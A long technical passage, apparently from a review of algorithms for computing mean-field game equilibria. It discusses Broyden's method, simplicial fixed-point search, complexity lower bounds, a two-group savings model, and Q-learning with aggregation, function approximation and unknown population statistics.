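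### Broyden's method

In the February 2025 version, Light proposed Broyden's method for games with several interaction variables. Broyden's method is a variant of Newton's method, which approximates f as linear near the current point and moves to where that approximation is zero. Newton's method needs the matrix of slopes, which records how much each residual changes with each variable. Estimating these slopes directly would take n extra evaluations of f per step, each with its own Q-learning run and population simulation.

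Broyden's method instead keeps an approximate slope matrix B and corrects it with evaluations that the search has already made. Let u = m_t − m_{t−1} be the last step and Δf the resulting change in the measured residual. The update is

B_t = B_{t−1} + (Δf − B_{t−1}u)uᵀ/(uᵀu).

The new matrix satisfies B_t u = Δf, so it reproduces the last observed change exactly. In directions perpendicular to u, where the step gave no information, it equals the old matrix. The next point is

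m_{t+1} = P(m_t − B_t⁻¹ f̂(m_t)),

where P moves any point outside the box to the nearest point inside. Light starts with the identity matrix, which makes the first step an ordinary round of repeated best response.

The method can be very fast. In the inspection game with exact residuals, a search starting from (0.5, 0.5) moves to (0.88, 0.73), then (0.95, 0.30), (0.64, 0.43), (0.68, 0.36) and (0.65, 0.35). After five evaluations it is within 0.013 of the equilibrium.

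But Light notes that Broyden's method has no general guarantee of convergence, and he suggests trying several starting points. The starting point can matter a lot in the crowd game from the previous section, where entering becomes more attractive as more players enter. For an entry cost of 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the game's equilibria are 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. With a single variable, Broyden's method reduces to drawing a line through the last two residuals.

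- From 0.7, the method converges to 0.993.
- From 0.6, it jumps to 0.24 on its second step and then converges to 0.5, the equilibrium that players themselves move away from.
- From 0.38, the second step leads to 1.53, which P moves back to 1. The estimated slope there has the wrong sign, so the next step also points out of the interval. The search stays at 1 with a residual of 0.0067, u is zero, and the formula for B divides zero by zero.

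Sampling errors also make the slope estimates less accurate as the search approaches a root, because the steps get shorter and the noise in Δf becomes large relative to u. If each residual has a standard error of 0.005, a step of 0.01 gives a slope estimate with a standard error of about 0.7.

The first version also had no entropy term. Without it, every component of F in the inspection game is 0 or 1 except at ties, and the residual vector has length at least 0.3 everywhere in the box. As in the entry game, a search that stops only when the residual is small would therefore never stop.

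### Simplicial search

The September 2026 revision replaces Broyden's method with a search based on the economist Herbert Scarf's 1967 method for approximating fixed points. The search divides the box into simplices, which are intervals in one dimension, triangles in two and tetrahedra in three. In two dimensions, the analyst can draw a square grid and cut every square along a diagonal.

Each vertex m^j of the grid has a current estimate F̂^j of the population's response there. Linear interpolation extends these estimates to a continuous function on the whole box, which approximates F. If a point is a weighted average of a triangle's three vertices, its estimate is the same weighted average of the estimates at those vertices.

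A simplex contains a fixed point of this approximation if there are weights w₀, …, w_n such that

w_ℓ ≥ 0, Σ w_ℓ = 1, and Σ w_ℓ (F̂^ℓ − m^ℓ) = 0,

where the sums run over the simplex's n + 1 vertices. To picture the test, draw an arrow at each vertex from its position to its estimated response. The simplex passes if some weighted average of the arrows is zero, which requires them to point in sufficiently different directions. With one variable, the test asks whether the estimated residual has opposite signs at the two ends of an interval, or is zero at one of them. The test is therefore a generalisation of the sign change in bisection.

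At least one simplex always passes. The estimates all lie inside the box, so the interpolated function maps the box into itself. The function is also continuous, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. That point lies in some simplex, and its weights there satisfy the three conditions. This holds even if the estimates are inaccurate, as long as they lie in the box.

Light's Algorithm 3 gives every vertex the same initial estimate, an arbitrary point m⁰. It then repeats three steps:

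1. Find a simplex that passes the test with the current estimates.
2. At each of its n + 1 vertices, continue the stored learning run with H more observations and the stored population simulation with K more transitions. Compute new estimates F̂^j from the results and leave all other vertices unchanged.
3. Report the vertex of this simplex with the smallest estimated residual, together with its learned policy and simulated population.

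For the inspection game, a grid with steps of 0.25 has 25 vertices and 32 triangles. The table shows a search that starts from m⁰ = (0.2, 0.1) and evaluates F without error.

| Round | Triangle that passes | Vertices evaluated for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (0.25, 0), (0.25, 0.25) | all three |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25), (0.75, 0.5) |
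| 4 | (0.5, 0.25), (0.75, 0.25), (0.75, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The first triangle passes because it contains m⁰ and the interpolated function initially equals m⁰ everywhere. The new estimates make this triangle fail, and another passes instead. After the fourth round, the last triangle still passes with correct values at all its vertices, so the search stays there. It has evaluated eight of the 25 vertices.

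In the last triangle, the weights 0.375, 0.071 and 0.554 give an interpolated fixed point of (0.656, 0.388), which is within 0.025 of the equilibrium. The algorithm returns the vertex (0.75, 0.5) instead, because it has a policy and a population only for the vertices. The residual at that vertex is still 0.34, so a useful answer requires a much finer grid.

### Theorem 3 and the size of the grid

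Theorem 3 assumes that every vector m leads to a unique invariant distribution, and that Q-learning meets its usual conditions at every vertex the search selects infinitely often. Then for any ε > 0 there is a grid size h_ε such that, if no simplex has a diameter above h_ε, then with probability one, from some round onwards, the reported interaction vector, policy and population are together within ε of those of some equilibrium of the regularized game. The theorem allows several equilibria and does not rule out that the search keeps moving between them.

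H and K can be any fixed positive integers. Theorem 2, which covers a single variable, needs an infinite learning run at each midpoint because bisection never returns to a discarded half, whereas the simplicial search discards nothing. If a poor estimate sends the search to the wrong simplex, it collects more data there, and that simplex eventually fails the test unless it is close to an equilibrium.

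This holds because the grid has finitely many vertices. After some round, the search never again selects any vertex that it selects only finitely often. The remaining vertices receive unlimited data, so their estimates converge to the true values of F. Every simplex selected late in the search therefore has accurate estimates at all its vertices. Estimates elsewhere may stay wrong, but the test for the selected simplex does not use them.

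A fixed grid leaves an error even with unlimited data. Light bounds it in Proposition 5, which uses b, ω_M and ω_λ from his error analysis. These limit the distance to the nearest equilibrium, the change in M, and the change in the regularized policy and population. If the simplex has diameter h and the estimates at its vertices are within e of the truth, every vertex is within

b(h + ω_M(ω_λ(h)) + e)

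of an equilibrium. To prove this, Light takes the weighted average of the true residuals at the vertices. By the test, this average would be zero if the estimates were exact, so it is at most e. The residual at any one vertex differs from the average by at most the amount that f can change across the simplex, which is h for the change in m plus ω_M(ω_λ(h)) for the change in F.

In the inspection game with λ = 0.1, F changes by at most 2.5 times the change in m. A grid with 400 intervals per variable has h = 0.0035, which limits the residual to 0.012 if the estimates are exact.

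The bound gets much worse when λ is small. With λ = 0.0001, as in most of Light's applications, F can change 2,500 times as much as m. To guarantee a residual of 0.01, the grid would need about 350,000 intervals per variable, or 125 billion vertices. Unlike bisection, linear interpolation works well only if F changes little between neighbouring vertices.

### A savings model with two groups

Light tests the algorithm on a savings model like Aiyagari's, but with two equally large groups of households. A household's productivity is either 1 − d or 1 + d, and it usually stays the same from one period to the next. The first group has low productivity 90 per cent of the time, and the second has high productivity equally often.

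The two interaction variables are the groups' average wealth levels, Q₁ and Q₂. Wages and interest rates depend only on aggregate capital, (Q₁ + Q₂)/2, so if households cared only about consumption, bisection over capital would be enough. But a household with wealth x in group j receives the payoff

log c + 0.2 log(1 + x/Q_j),

where c is its consumption. The second term makes households value their wealth relative to their own group's average. An extra unit of wealth adds 0.2/(Q_j + x) to this term, so the motive to save for status is weaker in a richer group. Two populations with the same capital can therefore save differently if the groups' averages differ.

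Each household has 15 possible wealth levels and 19 possible saving rates, and β = 0.95. At every selected vertex, the code solves an estimated model instead of running Q-learning. It keeps the sample averages used in the estimates and updates them on each visit. Light proves in an appendix that this estimator also converges in the way Theorem 3 requires.

The search first uses a grid with 40 intervals per variable. The result becomes the initial estimate at every vertex of a second grid with 400 intervals.

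| | d = 0.25 | d = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth, group 1 | 1.142 | 0.944 |
| Average wealth, group 2 | 1.690 | 1.931 |
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Aggregate capital | 1.416 | 1.438 |
| Net interest rate | 3.08% | 2.99% |
| Estimated residual | 0.0016 | 0.0036 |

Raising d leaves average productivity at 1 but moves the groups' averages from 0.8 and 1.2 to 0.6 and 1.4. The wealth gap grows from 0.548 to 0.987, and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by about half. Capital and the interest rate hardly change.

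The changes in the group averages, −0.198 and 0.241, are more than 50 times the larger residual, so the increase in inequality is not a numerical artefact unless f is very flat near the equilibrium. The change in aggregate capital is only 0.022, about six times the larger residual, so its sign is less certain.

Light sets λ = 0.01 in this model, 100 times the value in his other applications. This keeps F smooth enough for a grid of manageable size, but it weakens the guarantee for the original game. With 19 actions, a household's total loss is at most 0.01 × log(19)/0.05 = 0.59. Because the payoff is logarithmic in consumption, this bound is equivalent to losing 3 per cent of consumption in every period. The true loss is probably smaller, as it was in the entry game, but Light does not report it.

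### The cost of added dimensions

Dividing each variable's range into q intervals gives a grid with (q + 1)^n vertices and n!·q^n simplices. The finer grid in the savings model has 160,801 vertices and 320,000 triangles. For q = 40, the numbers grow with n as follows.

| Interaction variables | Vertices | Simplices | Vertices updated per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 40 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,681 | 3,200 | 3 |
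| 3 | 68,921 | 384,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.8 million | 61 million | 5 |
| 5 | 116 million | 12.3 billion | 6 |

The search samples only the vertices of simplices that pass the test, so these counts do not measure how much data it needs. With two variables, 1,000 rounds can involve at most 3,000 different vertices, however fine the grid is. Sampling all 160,801 vertices would take 48 billion simulated transitions if each vertex required as many as a midpoint in the inventory game, but the search may need only a small fraction of that.

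The analyst also doesn't have to test every simplex. Light suggests starting with the one selected in the previous round and searching the rest only if it fails. Most of the rest can be skipped, because if none of a simplex's vertices have been sampled, their estimates all equal m⁰, and the simplex passes only if it contains m⁰. In the standard triangulation, a vertex belongs to at most (n + 1)! simplices, which is six for two variables and 720 for five. After sampling N vertices, the analyst therefore has to test at most (n + 1)!·N simplices, plus those that contain m⁰. Unsampled vertices don't need to be stored in memory.

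The number of vertices the search samples before it settles is important, but Theorem 3 does not bound it. The search took four rounds in the small example, but in an unfavourable game it could sample much of the grid.

### What any search must pay

Computer scientists have studied how many function evaluations an algorithm needs to find a fixed point when it has no other information about the function. In the standard version, the algorithm searches a grid with N points along each side. Each evaluation gives the direction in which the function moves a grid point, and neighbouring points never move in opposite directions.

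*Paths Beyond Local Search* (Chen and Teng, 2007) reports that Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that, in the worst case, any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of N evaluations for two variables and at least on the order of N^(n−2) for n variables. Chen and Deng later raised the second bound to N^(n−1) and found an algorithm that needs at most 7N^(n−1) evaluations, so for any given n the bound can be improved by at most a constant factor.

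With two variables, the divide-and-conquer algorithm evaluates all the points along a line that cuts the box in half. It then uses the directions around the edge of each half to determine which half must contain a fixed point. This is bisection, except that each cut requires evaluating a whole line of points instead of one. The lines get shorter as the region shrinks, so the total number of evaluations remains proportional to N.

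For the finer grid in the savings model, the limit is about 2,800 evaluations, compared with 160,801 vertices. With five variables of 40 intervals each, the limit is about 20 million evaluations, compared with 116 million vertices. A better algorithm can therefore make the number of evaluations grow roughly as if there were one fewer variable, but it cannot do better than that in the worst case.

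Randomization does not help much either. Chen and Teng proved that a randomized algorithm needs at least (N/c^n)^(n−1) evaluations on average in the worst case, for some constant c. They contrast this with the search for a local maximum, where randomization reduces the number of evaluations from the order of N^(n−1) to at most √n·N^(n/2). A search for a maximum can sample many random points and climb from the best one. The function's value rises all along the path to a maximum, so the best sample is likely to be near the end. A path to a fixed point has no such measure of progress, so an algorithm that lands on it has no way to determine how much of the path remains.

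The response functions of games are no easier than the arbitrary functions in these bounds, because every continuous function F from the box into itself is the response function of some game. For any F, one such game has a single action and one state for each corner of the box, and M is the population's average corner. Every period, when M = m, each player moves to a random corner, whatever its current state, with probabilities that make the average corner F(m). The response to m is therefore F(m). This game satisfies Light's assumptions. A simulator does not help, since a simulated transition at m is a random corner with mean F(m), which an algorithm that knew F(m) could generate itself. The number of different values of m at which the analyst must run the simulator is therefore on the order of N^(n−1) in the worst case.

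The extra computation is most noticeable when the analyst wants more precision. With one variable, one more decimal digit takes three or four more rounds of bisection. With two variables, it multiplies the worst-case number of evaluations by ten, and with five variables, by 10,000.

An analyst with many computers may care more about the number of successive rounds than about the total number of evaluations. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) studies algorithms that choose all the points for a round at once. For n ≥ 2 variables and a fixed number k of rounds, the required number of evaluations for an accuracy of ε is on the order of

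(1/ε)^((n^(k+1) − n^k)/(n^k − 1)).

With two variables, the exponent is 2 for one round, 4/3 for two and 8/7 for three. For ε = 1/400, ignoring constants, one round takes 160,000 evaluations, two take about 2,900 and three take about 940, compared with 400 when the number of rounds is unlimited. A few rounds of parallel evaluation therefore achieve most of the possible saving. The result holds for deterministic and randomized algorithms.

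### When the model is known

Knowing the formulas for payoffs and transitions gives an analyst more to work with than the values of F, but the problem may still be hard. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, by Yardim, Goldman and He, proves that several classes of mean-field games are PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

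The first result in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* covers stationary games in which transition probabilities depend on the population shares through arithmetic operations, maxima and minima, and have bounded slope. Finding a distribution that is approximately unchanged after one period is PPAD-complete even when the policy is fixed, so the difficulty arises without any optimisation, as in the two-state game with one action.

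The proof encodes a calculation in the distribution of a population across states. There is one base state and one other state for each of the V numbers in the calculation, and a number p is represented by a population share of p/(8V). With ten numbers, for example, 0.4 becomes a share of 0.005. Players in the other states return to the base after one period. The probability of moving from the base to a given state is set so that the inflow equals the required value, such as a weighted sum of the shares in two other states. A distribution that stays constant must then satisfy all the calculation's equations at once, including those that depend on one another. Finding such a solution is a known PPAD-complete problem.

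In this construction, transitions depend on many separate population shares, and the number of shares grows with the size of the calculation. The result therefore does not apply to games with two or three interaction variables and a fixed accuracy, for which searching the whole grid takes polynomial time. But it suggests that no method will remain fast on all games as the number of variables grows, even when the model is known.

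Two variables are enough to make the general problem hard if the required accuracy can grow. *Computing Nash Equilibria* (2006) considers fixed-point problems on grids where a short program computes the function. Its proof starts with the problem on a two-dimensional grid with 2^k points along each side, which was already known to be PPAD-complete, and repeatedly folds the grid into more dimensions with shorter sides. The problem stays PPAD-complete even when each side has only eight points, so low precision in many variables can also make it hard.

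The other results of Yardim and colleagues concern two-period games in which the population affects payoffs but not transitions. With payoffs built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete at some fixed accuracy level. The problem is also PPAD-complete when payoffs are linear in the population shares, but only if the required accuracy is part of the input, so a fast method for rough answers may still exist. The proof for linear payoffs turns an ordinary two-player game into a population game. As in the inspection game, half the population takes the role of each player, and the share that chooses a strategy stands for the probability of playing it.

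### Games that are easier than the worst case

These results do not imply that a particular economic model is hard to solve. Repeated best response converges with any number of variables if the best-response map is a contraction, and some games have a structure that allows nested bisection.

In the nested search, the analyst fixes m₂ and uses bisection over m₁ to find where the first residual is zero. The second residual at that point shows whether to raise or lower m₂. If the inner search has exactly one root for every m₂, that root varies continuously with m₂, and the outer search converges for the same reason as ordinary bisection. The inner root is unique, for example, if F₁ never increases with m₁, as when players in the first group avoid one another. Finding both variables to within about 0.001 takes roughly 10 × 10 = 100 evaluations, far fewer than the worst-case bound for a grid that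 fine. In the inspection game, F₁ does not depend on m₁, so the nested search needs even fewer evaluations.

If the inner search has several roots, the one it finds can jump as m₂ changes, and the outer residual can then jump past zero without reaching it. An analyst with only a simulator usually cannot rule this out in advance, but can check the final residual. This check also makes it reasonable to combine methods. For instance, the analyst can start Broyden's method from a point found by a coarse simplicial search, and return to that search with a finer grid if Broyden's method fails.

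## Large state spaces

The largest game that Light solves has 231 individual states. In this game, which appears only in the February 2025 version, an online seller's state combines a rating from 0 to 5 in half-star steps with a review count from 0 to 20. With three levels of investment in quality, the Q-table has 693 entries. Realistic models can be far larger. Recording which of 100 regions each seller serves would raise the number of entries to 69,300. A firm with ten different plants, each at one of ten capacity levels, has 10 billion states, even if its rivals care only about average total capacity.

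### What grows and what does not

The number of steps in the outer search over m does not depend on the number of states. Ten midpoints locate m to within 0.1 per cent of its range whether a player has two states or 10 billion. But the work at each midpoint can grow enormously with the number of states.

Finding a best response takes more computation when the state space is large, because every pass of value iteration covers every state and action. For the sellers with regions, an analyst who estimates a model with a general transition table has to fill in 1.6 billion entries.

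The learner also needs more data. For β = 0.95 and an error of 0.1, the sample bound for ordinary Q-learning is about 16 million per state-action pair, so the total rises from 11 billion samples for the original sellers to 1.1 trillion for the sellers with regions. This is a worst-case bound, but any method that fills in a table must visit each pair at least once, and even that is infeasible for the firm with ten plants.

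The time the simulated population takes to settle depends on how players move as well as on the number of states. A player who moves one level at a time, and is as likely to go up as down, needs on the order of n² periods to cross n levels. That is 1,600 periods for 40 levels and 160,000 for 400, which is close to the 200,000 transitions in Light's inventory experiment. But if the ten plants change independently, the whole firm takes only slightly longer to settle than a single plant.

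Measuring m can also take little computation. If total capacity ranges from 0 to 90, the average of 200,000 independent draws has a standard error of at most 0.10, even though the draws cover a tiny fraction of the 10 billion states. As in the capacity game, the analyst should bound the error in M directly, and can store a running average instead of the distribution.

The main difficulty is therefore finding the best response. In an appendix to the February 2025 version, Light suggests grouping similar states or replacing the Q-table with a function that has fewer parameters.

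### Grouping similar states

State aggregation puts similar states into groups and gives all states in a group the same Q-values. For example, the firm with ten plants could group its states by total capacity, which leaves 91 groups. It would then invest the same way whether its spare capacity was in its cheapest plant or its most expensive one. Light warns that aggregation can lead to very poor policies when the states in a group differ too much.

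The resulting error has a simple bound. Let e be the largest difference between the correct Q-values of two states in the same group for the same action. Let Π replace the values in each group by a weighted average, where the weights reflect how often the learner updates each state. As before, T_m is one pass of value iteration at m, and Q_m is the correct Q-function. With fixed weights, the learner's limit Q̂ satisfies Q̂ = ΠT_mQ̂. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two Q-functions, so

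‖Q̂ − Q_m‖ ≤ ‖ΠT_mQ̂ − ΠT_mQ_m‖ + ‖ΠQ_m − Q_m‖ ≤ β‖Q̂ − Q_m‖ + e,

and therefore ‖Q̂ − Q_m‖ ≤ e/(1 − β).

With β = 0.95, a difference of 0.01 within groups can produce an error of 0.2 in the Q-values, and more data will not remove it. But ΠT_m is still a contraction, so the learner has a unique limit. If the weights vary continuously with m, so does the learned policy, and bisection still converges.

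The analyst should group states only when learning the policy. The simulator can still track each player's full state, so the measured m is correct for the policy players actually use. Calculating the population from a transition matrix between groups would add a second error, because a player's next group generally depends on its exact state.

### Q-learning with a parametric function

Instead of a table, the learner can use a function Q(x,a;θ) with a parameter vector θ. In the linear case, the function is a weighted sum of chosen features of the state and action. For the sellers, a quadratic function of rating and reviews has six coefficients per action, or 18 in total, compared with 693 entries in the table. Data about one seller also change the estimates for sellers the learner has never observed.

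The learner tries to minimise the squared error

E[(y − Q(x,a;θ))²], with y = π + β max over a′ of Q(x′,a′;θ⁻),

where π is the observed payoff and x′ is the next state. The target y uses an older copy of the parameters, θ⁻. After each sample, the learner updates

θ ← θ + γ (y − Q(x,a;θ)) ∇_θ Q(x,a;θ),

treating y as a constant. Every N updates, it copies θ into θ⁻. In deep Q-learning, Q(x,a;θ) is a neural network and the older copy is the target network, which keeps the target from moving after every update. Light writes the target with an ordinary maximum. To aim for the regularized best response, as his revised theorem requires, an analyst would replace it with λ log Σ exp(Q(x′,a′;θ⁻)/λ).

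The update converges when the estimates are stored in a table, because the learner can correct each entry separately. If states share parameters, correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others, and the errors can grow without limit.

Suppose there is only one action and all payoffs are zero. State 1 leads to state 2, and a player in state 2 stays there. The learner represents the value of state 1 as θ and that of state 2 as 2θ. Both true values are zero, so θ = 0 represents them exactly. If θ⁻ is always equal to θ and β = 0.95, an update in state 1 multiplies θ by 1 + 0.9γ, while an update in state 2 multiplies it by 1 − 0.2γ. If the learner alternates between the two states with γ = 0.1, θ becomes about 730 times larger after 100 updates in each. The entropy term does not help, because with one action the smoothed maximum equals the Q-value.

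A target network slows the growth but does not stop it. If the learner fits θ fully to both states before copying it, the best fit is θ = 1.14θ⁻, so the error grows by 14 per cent with each copy.

A learner that follows one player would spend nearly all its time in state 2, and θ would converge to zero. Going through all states in turn causes the divergence here, although it is a good way to fill a table. Aggregation avoids the problem because it gives each group its own parameter, so no state's value is a multiple of another's.

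Even if the parameters converge, the policy can be poor. If investment is most valuable for sellers with middling ratings, but the learner models the benefit as linear in the rating, its estimates will be wrong for some sellers however much data it has.

### What recent convergence results allow

*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that the parameters of linear Q-learning converge to a bounded set, and gives a convergence rate. The proof does not assume that the features can represent the correct Q-function. It does require the learner to explore with a particular randomized rule that favours actions with high estimated values, so it does not cover schemes like the alternating updates above.

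Their theorem rules out explosive growth in such a learner's parameters, but this is not enough for Algorithm 2. The parameters can keep moving within the bounded set, and the policy can change with them. The measured response to m would then depend on when the learner stopped.

*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) proves that one form of regularized Q-learning converges, which is closer to what the search needs. Such a result would justify Algorithm 2 in a game where the result's conditions hold at every m and the limit is always the regularized best response. *On Gaussian approximation for entropy-regularized Q-learning with function approximation* gives a central limit theorem, but confidence intervals based on it would not reflect bias from unsuitable features, so they could be narrow and still miss the correct Q-value.

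Light says that guarantees for the learned policy carry over to the equilibrium. This makes his convergence theorem conditional, and his September 2026 revision still lists how well his algorithms perform with function approximation as an open question.

### An error that more data cannot remove

Let F̂(m) be the long-run response when everyone uses the policy that the learner settles on at m. If F̂ is continuous, bisection finds a root m̂ of m − F̂(m). At m̂, the population is consistent with the learned policy, so the two form an ε-MFE, where ε is the difference in payoff between an optimal policy and the learned one.

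If the learned Q-values are within η of the original game's Q-function and the player applies the logit rule to them, then

ε ≤ (2η + λ log A_max)/(1 − β).

The 2η arises because the learner may overestimate a bad action by η and underestimate the best one by η. The logit rule adds at most λ log A_max to the loss per period. A learner with a permanent error can therefore still give a useful equilibrium if η is small and F̂ is continuous.

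Suppose the learner in the entry game with λ = 0.1 always underestimates the value of entering by 0.05. At the correct regularized equilibrium, 0.571, this error lowers the response to 0.447. The search then settles at 0.536, and the discounted loss with β = 0.9 rises from 0.12 to 0.30. The root moves by only 0.036, much less than the response, because a lower m makes entry more attractive.

The measured residual is zero at m = 0.536, so the search does not reveal the error. If a single bad estimate had misdirected the search, the residual would have stayed away from zero. An analyst can check for the error by holding m at 0.536 and comparing payoffs directly. Always entering earns 0.064 per period, while the learned policy earns 0.034. Finding a better policy this way proves that the learner made a mistake, although failing to find one does not prove that the learned policy is optimal.

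Policy errors can be much more damaging when players want to follow the crowd. In the crowd game with an entry cost of 0.35 and λ = 0.1, the lowest equilibrium has 4.5 per cent participation. If the learner overestimates the value of entering by 0.05, players behave as if the cost were 0.30, and the only remaining equilibrium has 99.9 per cent participation. A search upwards from zero would then end at almost full participation instead of almost none.

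F̂ may also be discontinuous. Training a neural network twice at the same m can produce different policies, depending on its random starting parameters. Starting from the previous midpoint's network speeds up training, but the learned policy may then depend on the order in which the search visits midpoints. If F̂ jumps across the line F̂(m) = m, bisection converges to the jump and the residual never becomes small.

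### Deep learning in continuous spaces

A table is impossible when states are continuous. Fouque, Laurière and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control*, use two neural networks for such games. The actor gives the probabilities of actions, and the critic V estimates the value of each state. After a player moves from X to X′ and receives payoff r, the method computes

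δ = r + βV(X′) − V(X).

If δ is positive, the move turned out better than the critic predicted, so the critic raises its estimate for X and the actor makes the chosen action more likely.

The method stores its estimate of the population as a weighted list of visited states, and after each move it also shifts a small amount of weight to the new state X′. Fouque and colleagues note that payoffs and transitions often depend on the population through its mean, which the method can update directly. If the game has one interaction variable, the method then needs to store only one number for the population, however many dimensions the state has.

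They prove convergence first for an idealized deterministic version and then for versions that learn from samples. Their numerical tests use problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in one and two dimensions. These problems have explicit solutions, so they are good for checking accuracy, but they have far fewer dimensions than the problems that motivate neural networks.

Deep methods for more general games have had mixed results. They struggled in Cui and Koeppl's taxi problem but did about as well as exact calculation in Magnino and colleagues' preliminary test. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) addresses the memory problem in fictitious play by training one network to imitate the average of past policies. It also extends online mirror descent to avoid storing earlier Q-functions. The paper's methods outperformed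 earlier ones in its tests. None of these experiments measured how a deep learner performs inside a bisection over m.

### When nobody knows the interaction variables

So far the analyst has known which features of the population matter. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, study games in which players respond to a few statistics, but nobody has specified what these are. The statistics are averages,

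m = Σ_{x,a} ν(x,a) f(x,a),

where ν is the joint distribution of states and actions in the population, and f assigns d numbers to each state and action. The learner has to find f as well as the payoffs and transitions.

The games last H periods, and values are harder to learn than in a stationary game because the policy and population can change from period to period. Suppose players first go left or right, and those on the left then receive a payoff equal to the share of players there. Going left is worth 1 if everyone else goes left and 0 if everyone else goes right, although the population is the same in both cases when the player chooses. A learner therefore needs the whole future path of the population m. In a stationary equilibrium m is constant, so its current value is enough.

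Makkar and colleagues assume that:

- a known, finite list of candidate models includes the true one;
- the numbers assigned by f are bounded;
- payoffs and transition probabilities change by at most a fixed amount per unit change in m;
- every transition probability is either zero or at least some τ > 0.

The last two conditions together imply that changing m cannot make an impossible transition possible. Light's ridesharing game violates the condition on τ, because a free driver gets no request with probability m, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

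The learner has no simulator. It has N recorded episodes, in which different populations used different policies. Each episode contains one player's states, actions and payoffs, along with the states and actions of K randomly sampled players in each period. The algorithm has three steps:

1. For each candidate model, average its f over the K sampled players to estimate m. Score the model by how well it predicts the recorded payoffs and transitions.
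2. Keep every model whose score is close to the best.
3. For each possible policy, take the highest payoff that a deviating player could earn under any remaining model, and subtract the lowest payoff that the policy itself could earn under any remaining model. Choose the policy for which this difference is smallest.

If the true model is among those kept, the difference in the third step is at least as large as the policy's true exploitability. The method thus avoids policies that look good only because the data contain little information about them.

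With high probability, the exploitability of the chosen policy is at most on the order of

√κ [√(cH log(|Θ|/p)/N) + √(cH/K)], with c = 1 + (H − 1)²,

plus any error from the optimisation in the third step. Here |Θ| is the number of candidate models and p is the allowed probability of failure. The number of individual states does not appear explicitly.

The coefficient κ measures how well accuracy on the recorded data carries over to an equilibrium and to deviations from it. If no recorded population crowded a particular road, two models can fit the data equally well but disagree about how slow that road becomes when crowded. κ can then be infinite, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. A sharper version of the theorem only requires the data to cover one policy with low exploitability and one good response to it, rather than every deviation.

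Running more episodes does not remove the error from sampling only K players in each episode. For H = 10, κ = 1 and K = 1,000, the second term is 0.91, ignoring unknown constants, while total payoffs range from 0 to 10. Reducing this term tenfold requires sampling 100,000 players per episode.

The algorithm is also computationally intractable, as Makkar and colleagues acknowledge, because it has to consider every policy under every remaining model. Their experiment therefore tests only whether a neural network can learn a useful summary of the population.

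### The routing experiment

In the experiment, each player sends goods from one of five origins to one of five destinations, through one of four nodes in a first layer and one of four in a second. There are 25 states and 16 actions, so the population's distribution over state-action pairs has 400 entries. But a route's cost depends only on congestion along its three edges, so all that players need to know about the population is the load on each of the network's 56 edges. The game lasts one period, so there are no transitions to learn.

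Makkar and colleagues train six networks to predict payoffs. All six take the player's own state and action as input, but they receive different information about the population.

| Network | Information about the population |
|---|---|
| Single-agent | None |
| Raw mean | Average of a simple encoding of the K sampled players |
| Learned mean field | Average of 56 learned numbers per sampled player |
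| Full distribution | Share of the K sampled players in each of the 400 categories |
| Finite-sample oracle | Edge loads calculated from the K sampled players |
| Exact oracle | True edge loads |

The simple encoding records a player's origin, destination and pair of intermediate nodes. Averaging it over players gives the loads on the 16 middle edges but not on the 40 outer ones. For example, if half the players start at each of two origins and half use each of two first-layer nodes, the average does not show which origin's players use which node. The learned network can keep this information because it processes each player's complete route before averaging.

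The experiment uses 1,000 to 200,000 recorded payoffs, 1 to 1,024 sampled players for each payoff, and five training runs. With the most data, the two oracles perform best, and about equally well, followed by the learned mean field, the raw mean and the single-agent network. This ranking holds for both payoff error and the exploitability of the policies computed from the fitted payoffs. Makkar and colleagues show how large these differences are only in plots.

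The network with the full distribution does worse on average than the learned mean field, even though its input contains more information. The 1,024 sampled players are spread over 400 categories, an average of fewer than three per category, so the shares are very noisy. An edge load combines many categories and has a standard error of at most 0.016. The two networks have almost the same number of parameters, 37,297 and 37,209, but the one with 400 inputs has much narrower inner layers. Makkar and colleagues note that a different design or longer training could change the result.

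With the true payoffs, their optimisation methods reach an exploitability of 9.58 × 10⁻⁶, on payoffs between 0 and 1. The equilibrium is relatively easy to find because each edge's delay rises with its own load, which makes this a potential game whose potential has a single peak. The experiment therefore tests how well the networks learn payoffs more than how well a search can find a difficult equilibrium.

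Learning a summary also does not make the outer search easy to compute. A simplicial grid over 56 variables would have about 7 × 10^16 vertices even with two points per variable. But if one learned number were enough, the analyst could run bisection on it inside the fitted model, between the lowest and highest values that f assigns to any state and action. The result would be an equilibrium of the fitted model and would reflect any errors in that model.

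### Guarantees for general model classes

*On the Statistical Efficiency of Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Huang, Yardim and He, 2024) also starts from a class of candidate models that vary smoothly with the population and include the true one. The learner can choose policies and collect new data, so it does not depend on what earlier populations did. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with a measure of how many different observations it takes to tell the candidate models apart, which can be much smaller than the number of states and actions.

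Huang, He and Krause (2024) strengthen this result in a paper on model-based learning. They show that, under similar assumptions, learning an equilibrium takes no more data than solving a logarithmic number of single-player problems.

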